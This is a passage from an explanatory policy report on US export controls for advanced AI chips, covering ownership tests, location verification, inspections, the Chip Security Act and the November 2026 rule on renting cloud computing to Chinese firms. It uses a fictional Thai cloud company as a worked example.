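| Buyer in Japan | Entity List alone | Affiliates Rule, if in force | Ultimate-parent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned by a listed Chinese company | No licence, unless BIS names the buyer too | Licence | Licence |
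| Wholly owned by an unlisted Chinese company | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| 60% owned by a listed Singaporean company with no Chinese parent | No licence | Licence | No licence |
| 49% owned by a listed Chinese company, 51% by a Japanese founder | No licence | No licence | No licence on paper |
| Wholly Japanese, but secretly reselling to China | No licence | No licence | No licence |

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule matters less for AI chips than it might seem, because the ultimate-parent test already covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It matters more for affiliates of listed companies based outside China, and for the many other goods that the ultimate-parent test doesn't cover.

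The last row best describes most of the known smuggling cases. No ownership test can catch a buyer that lies about where the chips are going, though any seller who knows about the plan is still liable. The fourth row is difficult for honest sellers because a large minority stake held by a listed company is only a warning sign, but the minority owner may really be in charge if it supplied all the money.

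### The guidance of May 2026

The status of the ultimate-parent test was confusing for a year after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had absorbed the part of the test covering the most powerful chips. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, added to the confusion on 12 May 2026 when it decided that BIS's announcement was itself a "rule" and could not formally take effect until BIS sent it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, think the GAO's decision had little practical effect because the GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything.

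BIS clarified on 31 May that its non-enforcement policy had never covered companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau. So a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, had needed a licence throughout.

The guidance was much more lenient about chips that such companies already had. "Bona fide operators" of data centres could continue using, storing and servicing them "until further notice". Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS did not define a bona fide operator or say when further notice might come. One supply-chain source believed that hundreds of thousands of chips had reached Chinese subsidiaries in the preceding year. If so, the subsidiaries could probably keep using most of them.

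BIS gave sellers no such assurance about past sales, and referred them to its procedure for disclosing their own violations. A seller could reasonably argue that BIS had caused the misunderstanding and taken a year to correct it. That argument would be a poor defence for a seller who knew about the older requirement, but it might make prosecutors reluctant to bring a case over those sales, even after the clarification.

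### Five countries that need a licence

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever owns the buyer. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Lanta's order would now need a licence because Lanta is in Thailand, and officials would see the order before any chips moved. If the reseller sent the servers on from Singapore without applying for a licence, it would break the law even if Lanta were honest.

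Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from licensing, though Morrison Foerster notes that whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must report it to BIS. The exemption is sensible because it spares the big American cloud companies, which account for much of the trade, from applying for licences. But a company with an American address isn't necessarily honest. Hao Global was a Texas company, and Janford Realtor was in Florida. If BIS doesn't read the reports promptly, a front company in Houston could be more useful to a smuggler than one in Kuala Lumpur.

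Smugglers may also respond by shifting their operations to other countries. In October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirements to many places outside China, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but not to Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. Those three then featured in most of the big diversion cases. This looks like displacement, but it could equally reflect the region's existing role in electronics trade and its data-centre boom. Taiwan is still not among the places covered, although the servers in the Super Micro case allegedly passed through it.

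Moving to another country makes smuggling harder, however. Singapore and Malaysia have many real data centres and a great deal of lawful trade, so an extra 2,000 chips are hard to notice there. The same order from a country with three small data centres would stand out. A smuggler would also need new companies, new freight forwarders and a new cover story. Naming the busiest hubs therefore probably reduces diversion, even if some of it reappears elsewhere.

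The commerce secretary can deal with displacement by adding countries to the list. BIS has warned that it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions, a lower status in the US export control system, or action against the companies involved. The threat might persuade a government to police its resellers. It might also make officials less willing to report diversion they find, if reporting it could put their country on the list.

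### A chip registry and trade data

Licences and customer checks record one sale, but a registry could track the chip through later sales. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central BIS database of serial numbers and owners. Nvidia would enter each chip when it left the factory, and every seller would record the next owner. If Lanta claimed to own 616 chips but the registry showed 2,048, BIS would have a reason to visit. If police found an H200 in a suitcase, they could look up its last declared owner and ask how it got there.

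The registry would initially miss the many chips already sold, unless their owners came forward. Smugglers would not record their own sales, so a diverted chip would still appear to belong to its last lawful owner. They could also forge serial numbers, and the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly put copied labels on dummy servers, so BIS would need to check some entries against working chips. Covering resales abroad would require help from foreign companies and governments, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every country would give it.

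Trade statistics can reveal diversion without anyone's cooperation. An analyst could compare a country's imports of servers with its data-centre capacity, or look for a sudden rise in its exports of computer equipment to Hong Kong. Electricity use provides a cross-check. At the power per chip assumed for Lanta, the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed reportedly imported would need about 220 megawatts, and a power company would notice a customer of that size.

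But customs categories are broad and mix AI servers with much cheaper computers. Hsu's paperwork described H100s and H200s as "Computer Servers", which would look unremarkable in a national total. Undeclared goods don't appear in the statistics. The figures also tend to arrive weeks or months late. Trade data is therefore better for deciding which country or company to investigate than for stopping a shipment.

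### What sellers and the named countries object to

Sellers can fairly complain that BIS asks them to find owners whom some governments allow to stay hidden. A reseller in Singapore cannot compel a company in the British Virgin Islands to name its shareholders. It can refuse the sale, but a rule that treated unclear ownership as grounds for refusal would hurt many ordinary investment funds. Requiring the fullest checks only above a certain order size, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, would reduce that burden. A further worry is that a registry of who owns which chips would reveal every supplier's customers to anyone who obtained it.

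The named countries object partly to the lack of explanation. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises BIS for never explaining why Brazil is on a list with four South-East Asian hubs. It suggests the reason may be a data centre that TikTok, founded by the Chinese company ByteDance, has planned in the port of Pecém. Brazil doesn't feature in any of the prosecutions described above. If BIS published its criteria, a government would at least know how to get off the list.

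Malaysia has more at stake because its data-centre industry has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). A Malaysian operator now has to wait for a licence, while a nearby American competitor does not. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government told operators to comply but also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on serving third parties.

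Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepts that the US may restrict where American companies send the chips they make in Malaysia, but he does not accept that it may stop Chinese companies from investing there and producing chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, raised a more practical objection in parliament on 1 December 2026. He asked how Washington expected Malaysia to enforce the controls "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", and requested a list of buyers. The request is reasonable. BIS keeps US shipment filings confidential for commercial and security reasons, but it could share some of the information with a foreign government without publishing it. The November rule should make this easier, because BIS will learn who is importing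 new chips into Malaysia from licence applications and the reports on American buyers. Those records will not cover chips that arrived earlier, including those in the Megaspeed case.

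## Confirming where chips are after sale

Even a complete list of Malaysia's importers would only show where the chips were meant to go. A buyer can move a server in an afternoon, and BIS has few ways to notice. Proposals for checking a chip's location range from sending an inspector to having the chip show roughly where it is.

### Measuring distance by delay

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond through glass fibre, so the time a chip takes to answer a message puts an upper limit on its distance from the sender.

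Chips such as the H100 contain a secret cryptographic key that is different in every chip. To check a chip's location, a "landmark server" at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and the time. The signature shows which chip answered, and the random number stops anyone from preparing the answer in advance. The distance follows from the delay:

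maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server within 5 milliseconds is within 500 km of that server. Lanta Compute, the fictional Thai cloud company, has its data hall outside Bangkok, about 800 km from the nearest part of China. If its chips reply to a server in Bangkok within 5 milliseconds, they are not in China. Even if the signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, the chips could be at most 750 km from the server.

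The method works less well near a border. Taipei is only about 170 km from the nearest Chinese territory, so a server there would need a reply within 1.7 milliseconds to show that a chip is outside that territory. Indirect cable routes, network equipment and the chip's signing of the reply all add delay, and every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the apparent distance. A chip that really is in Taipei could easily fail the test. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest dense networks of landmark servers near the places with the highest risk of diversion.

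The location measurement is deliberately coarse. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) presents this as an advantage because it lets the server confirm that a chip is outside China without revealing the chip's address or what it is computing.

A chip can respond only when it is switched on and connected. Much of the alleged diversion in the Super Micro case took place while chips were in warehouses or on planes, so the method would not have caught those servers on the way to China. But if every server had been required to respond from Southeast Asia within, say, 30 days of delivery, hundreds would have been noticeably overdue by the summer of 2025. The response delay also doesn't show who is using a chip, since a customer in Shanghai can rent one in Bangkok.

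Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways to falsify a reading. The owner can slow the chip's replies, which hides its location but cannot make a distant chip look close. An unusually fast private line can make a chip look closer than it is if the system judges distance by typical internet delays instead of the physical limit on signal speed. An attacker who controls a landmark server can make it report any time they choose.

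CNAS adds that companies don't usually design commercial chip security to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. If someone extracted a chip's key, another machine could answer in its place. Each chip has its own key, so a broker with thousands of chips to deliver would have to repeat the extraction for each one, unless a single flaw made all the keys easy to extract.

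Since a diverted chip can always answer late or not at all, the system is useful only if somebody follows up on missing replies.

### The prototype and Nvidia's own tool

Engineers have already built a rudimentary version of location verification for the H100. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) calls the approach one of the most promising answers to smuggling.

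Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the firmware (the built-in software that runs the chip) and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. Their figures come from Brass and Aarne's earlier paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*. Even the highest annual figure is about a sixth of the price of Lanta's order for 256 servers. The estimates cover building and running the system but not investigating chips that fail to respond, which could easily cost more.

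In December 2025 Nvidia announced a similar tool, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The location feature uses communication delays to estimate a chip's distance from Nvidia's servers. It will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, so it would initially miss the H100s and H200s involved in many of the known smuggling cases.

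The tool was also optional, so a smuggler would not install it. Nvidia has since decided to make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers, according to Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026). It announced the tighter measures on 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify about smuggling. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that Huang told the Senate hearing on 3 December he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips.

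### Inspectors, cameras and returned chips

Delay measurements depend on the chip responding as intended, so Avellar and Grunewald propose combining them with other checks. They rate each method by how reliably it would catch three kinds of evader: state-linked organisations, companies that buy through fronts, and brokers set up to supply barred buyers. These ratings are their own judgements, as are their ratings for customer checks.

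| Method | Rated effectiveness | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips through shipping documents | Low | Not invasive | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Cost, staged equipment |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup | Faked video |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Faked video, staged equipment |
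| Return of randomly chosen chips | High | Relatively invasive | Swapped serial numbers, replicas |
| Signal delay | High | Not invasive | Silent chips, falsified readings |

The "high" rating for on-site inspection depends on a better inspection than the one that dummy servers allegedly fooled in the Super Micro case. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler ordered 2,400 chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then sent them to China. A more careful inspection would not have caught him, because the real chips were where they were supposed to be during the visit.

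Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to confirm the identity of the people showing them around, look for tampered labels and test that the machines work. A stronger check is to switch a chip on and have it sign a random number, since copying a label does not copy the key inside the chip. The inspector also needs a list of the chips that should be there. BIS requires inventory logs from data centres that it has approved in advance under its Validated End User programme, but its general record-keeping rules don't cover such logs.

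**Cameras** cost less than visits. The UN used remote-controlled cameras to watch missile-engine test stands in Iraq, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-evident housings. Each camera in a data centre could be placed in view of another, which would record anyone who interfered with it. In a directed tour, an employee carries the camera and the auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. This makes it harder to substitute AI-generated video. A convincing dummy server could still fool an auditor watching the video, so video works best alongside some proof from the chip itself.

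Avellar and Grunewald partly blame the IAEA's failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme on its early reliance on routine facility inspections. Chip inspectors have an advantage over nuclear inspectors because Nvidia knows how many chips it has made, so a chip that has gone to China is missing from somewhere else, whereas a secret nuclear site may leave nothing missing at the declared ones.

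Under **random returns**, BIS would pick serial numbers from a chip registry and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff would check the chips and send them back, and BIS could lend owners spares in the meantime. Data centres already replace broken chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that the centre replaced about 0.45% of them a year.

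A flight from southern China to Singapore takes about four hours, so meeting a 48-hour deadline doesn't prove that a chip was in the country. But a smuggler who had already sold the chip would have to persuade the buyer to shut down a server and lend the chip back, possibly several times a year. The larger practical problem may be that embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake H200. Some newer Nvidia systems also put several processors on one board, so an owner could not always send just one. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk countries, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

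### How many chips to check

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose 5% of a customer's chips are missing and an inspector checks 60 serial numbers at random. Each check has a 95% chance of finding the chip in place, so the chance that all 60 are in place is 0.95⁶⁰, about 4.6%. The inspector therefore finds at least one missing chip about 95% of the time.

The number of checks an inspector needs depends heavily on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. If 5% of the chips are missing, about 60 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, whether the site should have 2,000 chips or 100,000. If only 1% are missing, the same chance takes about 300 checks. When the share is very large, a handful is enough. Nvidia's count left about 37% of Megaspeed's reported imports unaccounted for. If those chips really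 were gone, ten random checks would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one missing.

The inspector has to draw the sample from the list of chips delivered, because a sample of the chips in the room can't include any missing ones. Fakes also reduce the odds of finding a missing chip. If half the missing chips have replicas good enough to pass, 5% missing looks like 2.5%, and the inspector needs about 120 checks instead of 60 for the same odds.

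An honest data centre's chips may not all match its list either. If it replaced 0.45% of its chips in the past year and never updated the list, 60 checks would find at least one discrepancy about 24% of the time. BIS could cut these false alarms to about 3% by investigating only when an inspector found two or more discrepancies, but the chance of catching a customer with 5% of its chips missing would fall to about 81%. Asking for repair records would probably be better, since a genuine replacement should leave an invoice and a broken chip.

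Sampling works well for detecting large diversions from a known customer, but it would be a poor way to search a whole country for something like the 400 A100s in the Florida case. In a country with 500,000 chips, BIS would need to check about 3,700 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Signal delay has a big advantage here because a server can query all 500,000.

### The Chip Security Act

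Congress is considering making some of these checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced a matching House bill, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the defence bill text released on 8 December includes chip-tracking requirements, but neither chamber had voted on it by the following day.

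An amendment from June 2026 sets out the scheme in detail, although the negotiators may have changed parts of it since. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Four kinds qualify:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
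- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another firm the commerce secretary considers reliable, backed by an American company's certified control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal;
- location checks by signal delay, using software or firmware;
- any other method that the secretary decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

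The commerce secretary chooses among them, after consulting the departments of State, Defense and Energy, and may set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American cloud company in Japan might only have to file statements, while Lanta might face audits and delay checks. This flexibility is sensible, but it means passing the act would not guarantee location tracking for any particular chip. Avellar and Grunewald quote an earlier version of the act that called for "mechanisms that implement location verification".

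If the act became law in December 2026, Commerce would have to recommend mechanisms to Congress within 210 days, by July 2027. It would have to propose rules within 270 days and finish them within a year, by December 2027. A review of possible improvements would follow within two years of enactment. The secretary could then take up to two more years, possibly until the end of 2030, to require those improvements.

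Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the bill's May 2025 version allowed only 180 days for the first mechanisms. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, also objects to the word "periodic". If a company knows when the auditors are coming, it can move incriminating equipment off the site, which is why nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice. The company could also borrow chips to fill its racks, and the sampling calculation above assumes that it hasn't. The text doesn't stop Commerce from ordering surprise audits, so the final rule could fix the problem, but regular announced visits would satisfy the act as written.

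The June text is also weaker on reporting than the March version that Rehman quotes. The March version obliged the final rule to require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, while under the June version the rule only "may include" that requirement. Without it, a seller might have no duty to report a chip that stopped responding. A central record of chips and their users is also optional.

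The act would do little about chips already abroad, because it covers them only when someone re-exports or transfers them. It also imposes no requirements on chips inside the United States, where some smugglers buy through American companies, as Hao Global did. Those smugglers won't arrange an audit before exporting. Nvidia could close much of this gap by installing the location software on every chip it makes, but the act wouldn't require it to.

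The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version of the bill would cost BIS $12 million between 2026 and 2031, mostly for the equivalent of ten extra staff. CBO expects companies that don't need a licence to spend little on supplying information. The estimate doesn't measure the total cost to industry, because it leaves out what licensed exporters would spend on the mechanisms. Federal accounting does not treat conditions on an export licence as a mandate.

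The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America notes that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. As a sponsor of the bill, Foster is not neutral, but Nvidia's decision to impose tracking on some customers supports his account. The complaint that the mandates are untested is fairer, because nobody has run such a system across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners might be trying to defeat it.

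### Back doors, privacy and kill switches

Nvidia's stated position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The company argues that criminals and hostile governments can also exploit a deliberate way into a chip. This worry has a precedent in the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency promoted in the 1990s and that had a built-in way for officials to read private data. CNAS, which supports security features in AI chips, cites the Clipper chip as an example of what not to build.

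China has raised the same concern. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, and referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and the regulator published no evidence that they did. Beijing also had a commercial reason to raise the concern, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. But even without proof, a buyer may prefer a supplier whose government isn't debating how to track its products. When Congress moved to put the chip measures into the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

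Supporters reply that a location check needs no back door. The chip signs a number, and the server confirms the reply and measures how long it took, without access to the customer's data or models. This is a good answer to the charge of spying on computations, but other risks remain. The software that answers the server is additional code with a network connection, and it could contain bugs. Some sensitive data centres keep their chips off the internet entirely and could not use the method without weakening that protection. They would need inspections or audited statements instead, both of which the bill allows.

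Location checks also raise a commercial privacy concern. Together, the replies from a company's chips show how many it runs in each region and when it adds more. Competitors and foreign intelligence services would value that information. If Nvidia ran the servers, it would know this about its customers, some of whom design competing chips. An independent operator could instead report only the chips that failed the check.

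Much of the debate treats reporting a chip's location and disabling the chip as the same feature. Foster originally wanted both, telling Reuters in May 2025 that he planned a bill to track chips and stop them from booting up without a proper licence. CNAS describes one way to disable chips, which it calls offline licensing. The chip needs a digital licence that covers a certain amount of work, after which it slows down or stops until its owner installs a new licence.

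An error in a location check leads to a phone call or an unnecessary visit for an honest customer, while an error in a disabling feature stops the customer's data centre from working. Someone who gained control of the licensing system could shut down many customers at once, though not immediately if those customers held unexpired licences.

But a Chinese company with a smuggled H200 can keep using it after a location report reveals where it is. The report can expose the seller and prevent the next shipment, while disabling the chip would also destroy its value to the buyer. Disabling would therefore deter smuggling more if it were secure, but CNAS thinks such features need substantial research before anyone relies on them against well-resourced attackers.

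The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, says the act "explicitly forbids" back doors, kill switches and spyware. The June text says only that nothing in the act may be construed to direct the secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip from working outside a set area) or anything that meaningfully undermines the chip's cybersecurity. So the act would not make Commerce require such features, but it doesn't clearly stop Commerce from requiring them under its other powers. A flat prohibition would answer Nvidia's objection better.

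The text also requires Commerce, in the review due two years after enactment, to consider any method it thinks appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use" of the chips. The review must assess how each method would affect a chip's performance, whether it would introduce new vulnerabilities, and how much it would cost to defeat on a large scale.

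## Controlling the use of chips over a network

Location checks do nothing about rented chips, which Chinese companies could usually use legally until November 2026.

### Why renting was legal

BIS long considered that no export takes place when a customer in China sends data to a server in Singapore and gets results back, because the customer receives no goods, software or know-how. BIS advised in January 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Similarly, BIS did not count it as an export when foreigners used a program on an American server, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

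The chip controls of October 2022 did not change this position, so Chinese companies that could no longer buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them. Google and Microsoft offered them Nvidia servers outside China, as Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*. ByteDance even rented chips in the United States, from Oracle, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Chinese companies exploiting sanctions loophole by accessing GPUs in the US*. After reports that ByteDance was also renting Blackwell chips, Nvidia replied that the rules allowed clouds outside the controlled countries "by design" (Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance*).

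BIS had some power over rentals. Avellar and Grunewald explain that it could attach conditions on cloud use to a chip export licence. It could also require a licence from Americans who help to train an AI model, if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for an organisation headquartered in a Country Group D:5 country. Neither power was much use against an ordinary Chinese AI company renting from a Malaysian firm that had bought its chips lawfully.

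Before BIS regulated these rentals, its enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese firms used Nvidia chips remotely, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips it cannot buy*. They were also compiling a more conventional list of countries with black markets.

### How much computing power China rents

*ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites Institute for Progress estimates that China will rent about 23% of its computing power abroad in 2026 and could rent 32% by 2027. About two-thirds of this demand is in South-East Asia, so data centres there would supply roughly 15% of China's computing power in 2026. This share can't be added to Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025, because Epoch left out chips that Chinese companies use abroad.

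It is harder to say how much of South-East Asia's data-centre capacity serves Chinese customers, because operators don't publish lists of tenants. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. The figure would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese, which is very unlikely. Both figures cover all data centres, not only those with AI chips.

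Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, depends heavily on rented chips for training and gives priority to overseas providers, according to Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (2026). Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

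This is a company's worst-case forecast, and BIS may license some of the services Moonshot uses. Chinese developers also face constraints other than chips. Z.AI, a rival, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but now may not do so until 2027. One of the sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation (training a model on a better model's answers). Meanwhile, Z.AI released a model with a quarter as many parameters and said a new design let it perform like a much larger one. If Moonshot is right, the rule could slow Chinese developers considerably but would not stop them.

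### The data-centre control

Since 19 November 2026, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips has needed a licence if they know that the chips are for a data centre that will supply "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The data centre can be in any foreign country. Computing power is "significant" if the chips concerned have a combined TPP of more than 12,000,000.

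The usual knowledge standard applies, so an exporter that received a copy of its customer's lease with ByteDance could not avoid liability by leaving it unread.

The table converts the limit into hardware, using Nvidia's published speeds:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within the limit | Most full servers or racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200, eight to a server | 15,832 | 757 | 94 servers |
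| B200, 72 to a rack | about 36,000 | about 333 | 4 racks |
| B300, 72 to a rack | about 60,000 | about 200 | 2 racks |

A data centre exceeds the limit once it has 758 H100s. At around $300,000 a server, 95 servers of H200s cost about $28.5 million, which is not much for an AI data centre. Garcia Herrero describes the threshold as so low that it covers almost any AI data centre. That is true of most with a large Chinese customer, but a data centre with no customers from the listed countries can be any size.

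Lanta Compute, the fictional Thai cloud company, has a hall with enough power for 77 servers of H200s. These have a combined TPP of about 9.8 million, so Lanta could rent all of them to one Chinese AI company and stay within the limit. All 256 servers that it ordered would have 32.4 million. The difference matters less in Thailand, because new chips for Lanta need a licence anyway. For a similar company in Japan or Finland, the data-centre control may be the only rule that requires a licence.

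It is less clear whether an operator should add up the computing power used by several Chinese customers. BIS refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If three unrelated Chinese firms each rent 400 H100s in the same building, each has 6.3 million TPP, but together they have 19 million. A cautious operator will use the total until BIS says otherwise.

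An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a large data centre into smaller ones, because the limit also applies across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a unified whole. The definition is sensible, but many ordinary cloud companies run their sites this way, so a company with a few hundred chips in each of five cities might have to count them together.

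**Later changes of use** also need a licence. Otherwise, an operator could buy chips for local customers and rent them to a Chinese company a month later. The EAR already define a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as a transfer, so BIS can regulate the change even if the chips stay where they are. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the data centre's owner or operator, must get the licence, even if they took no part in the original sale.

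**Existing services** can continue for 90 days. An operator that already supplied significant computing power to companies from the listed countries must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". BIS must grant the licence by then, so applying on the last day won't be enough. The threat is odd because it concerns the operator's future purchases and doesn't plainly make the existing service illegal. An operator with all the chips it needs might take the risk, but one that hopes to buy the next generation probably won't.

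BIS reviews applications case by case. This is more lenient than its policy on H200s for Chinese companies' own data centres outside China, where it presumes refusal. A Chinese company may therefore find it easier to rent chips abroad than to own them there. That makes some sense, because a company that rents out chips can cut off a customer's access.

### Measuring a customer's use

The limit covers capacity, meaning how fast a set of chips could work. The amount of work a customer actually does also depends on how long it uses the chips and how busy it keeps them:

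work = peak speed × utilisation × time × number of chips

An H100 has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. A customer who rents 500 of them for 30 days and uses 40% of their peak speed performs about 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations. A second customer who rents 1,000 H100s for ten days at the same utilisation performs only two-thirds as many. But only the second customer is over the limit, because its chips have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 15.8 million, compared with 7.9 million for the first customer's.

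Capacity is much easier to measure than utilisation. A cloud company knows how many chips it has assigned to each customer, because it charges for them by the hour. To measure utilisation, the company would have to monitor the chips' activity or power use, and a chip can look busy while it is waiting for data.

The drawback is that a patient customer can do a lot of work with few chips. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. A company with 757 H100s, just within the limit, could do the same work in about five months, compared with about two months on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips. A model like V3 would no longer be at the frontier, and Z.AI's delayed model has more than four times as many parameters. Still, the limit slows training on this scale but does not prevent it.

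BIS could add a second limit, on chip-hours per quarter, which providers could calculate from their bills. They would not need to know how heavily a customer used the chips, since chip-hours multiplied by peak speed gives the most work the customer could have done. A chip-hour limit would also clarify how to treat a customer that rents 200 chips on most days and 1,200 on a few. With only a capacity limit, the provider has to decide whether to count the peak or the average, and the peak is the safer choice.

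### Ways around the limit

A Chinese company could get around the limit by renting from several providers. If it rented 700 H100s from each of three unrelated data centres, no single rental would exceed the limit, but the company would have 2,100 chips, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. Training one model across three sites is difficult because the connections between them are much slower than those inside a building, but running a finished model is easy because each site can have its own copy. Some training can be spread out in the same way, because developers now improve models partly by having many copies attempt problems and training the model on the results.

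Each provider might not know about the other two, so BIS would have to add up the reports from all three, as it would for chip purchases split between companies.

Front companies are probably a bigger problem for rentals than for sales. A smuggler of physical chips needs freight forwarders and sometimes a warehouse of dummy servers, but a front company that rents chips needs little more than a bank account and a plausible website. BIS's rule covers "indirect" access, so a provider can't ignore it if it knows its Singaporean customer is passing the computing power on to a company in Beijing. A provider that has been fooled has not broken the rule. Unlike a chip seller, though, a provider that discovers the truth after six months can close the account and cut off the Chinese company's access to the chips.

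Some customers are hard to classify even when they are honest. A start-up might have Chinese founders, a Singaporean headquarters, engineers in Shanghai and a Chinese investor with 40% of the shares. Because the licence requirement depends on the headquarters and ultimate parent, it would not apply to this start-up. A Chinese company could also easily copy the start-up's structure.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems could become the largest gap. These systems choose which products to show a shopper or which video to play next, and BIS says they do not pose the same national security threat as other advanced AI. But ByteDance, which founded TikTok, develops both recommender systems and large language models, and it can use the same chips for both. A lease for 5,000 H100s to recommend videos would give it more than six times the limit. If it then used 1,000 of them to train a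 language model, it would need a licence for the change of use, but enforcing that requirement would depend on someone detecting the change.

Activity patterns can help distinguish running a recommender system from training a large model, because demand for recommendations rises and falls over the day with user activity, while training keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks. But companies also have to train recommender systems, and the newest ones use designs similar to those of language models. BIS could make the exemption for recommender systems safer by capping its size for each customer or requiring these systems to run on separate hardware.

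Finally, a provider could use Chinese chips instead of American ones. Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform 55% to 75% below the H100, according to Garcia Herrero, so a provider would need roughly 1,700 to 3,000 of them to match 758 H100s. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could violate US rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. For now, Chinese chips are too scarce for many foreign providers to switch, though that may change.

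### Identity checks and audits

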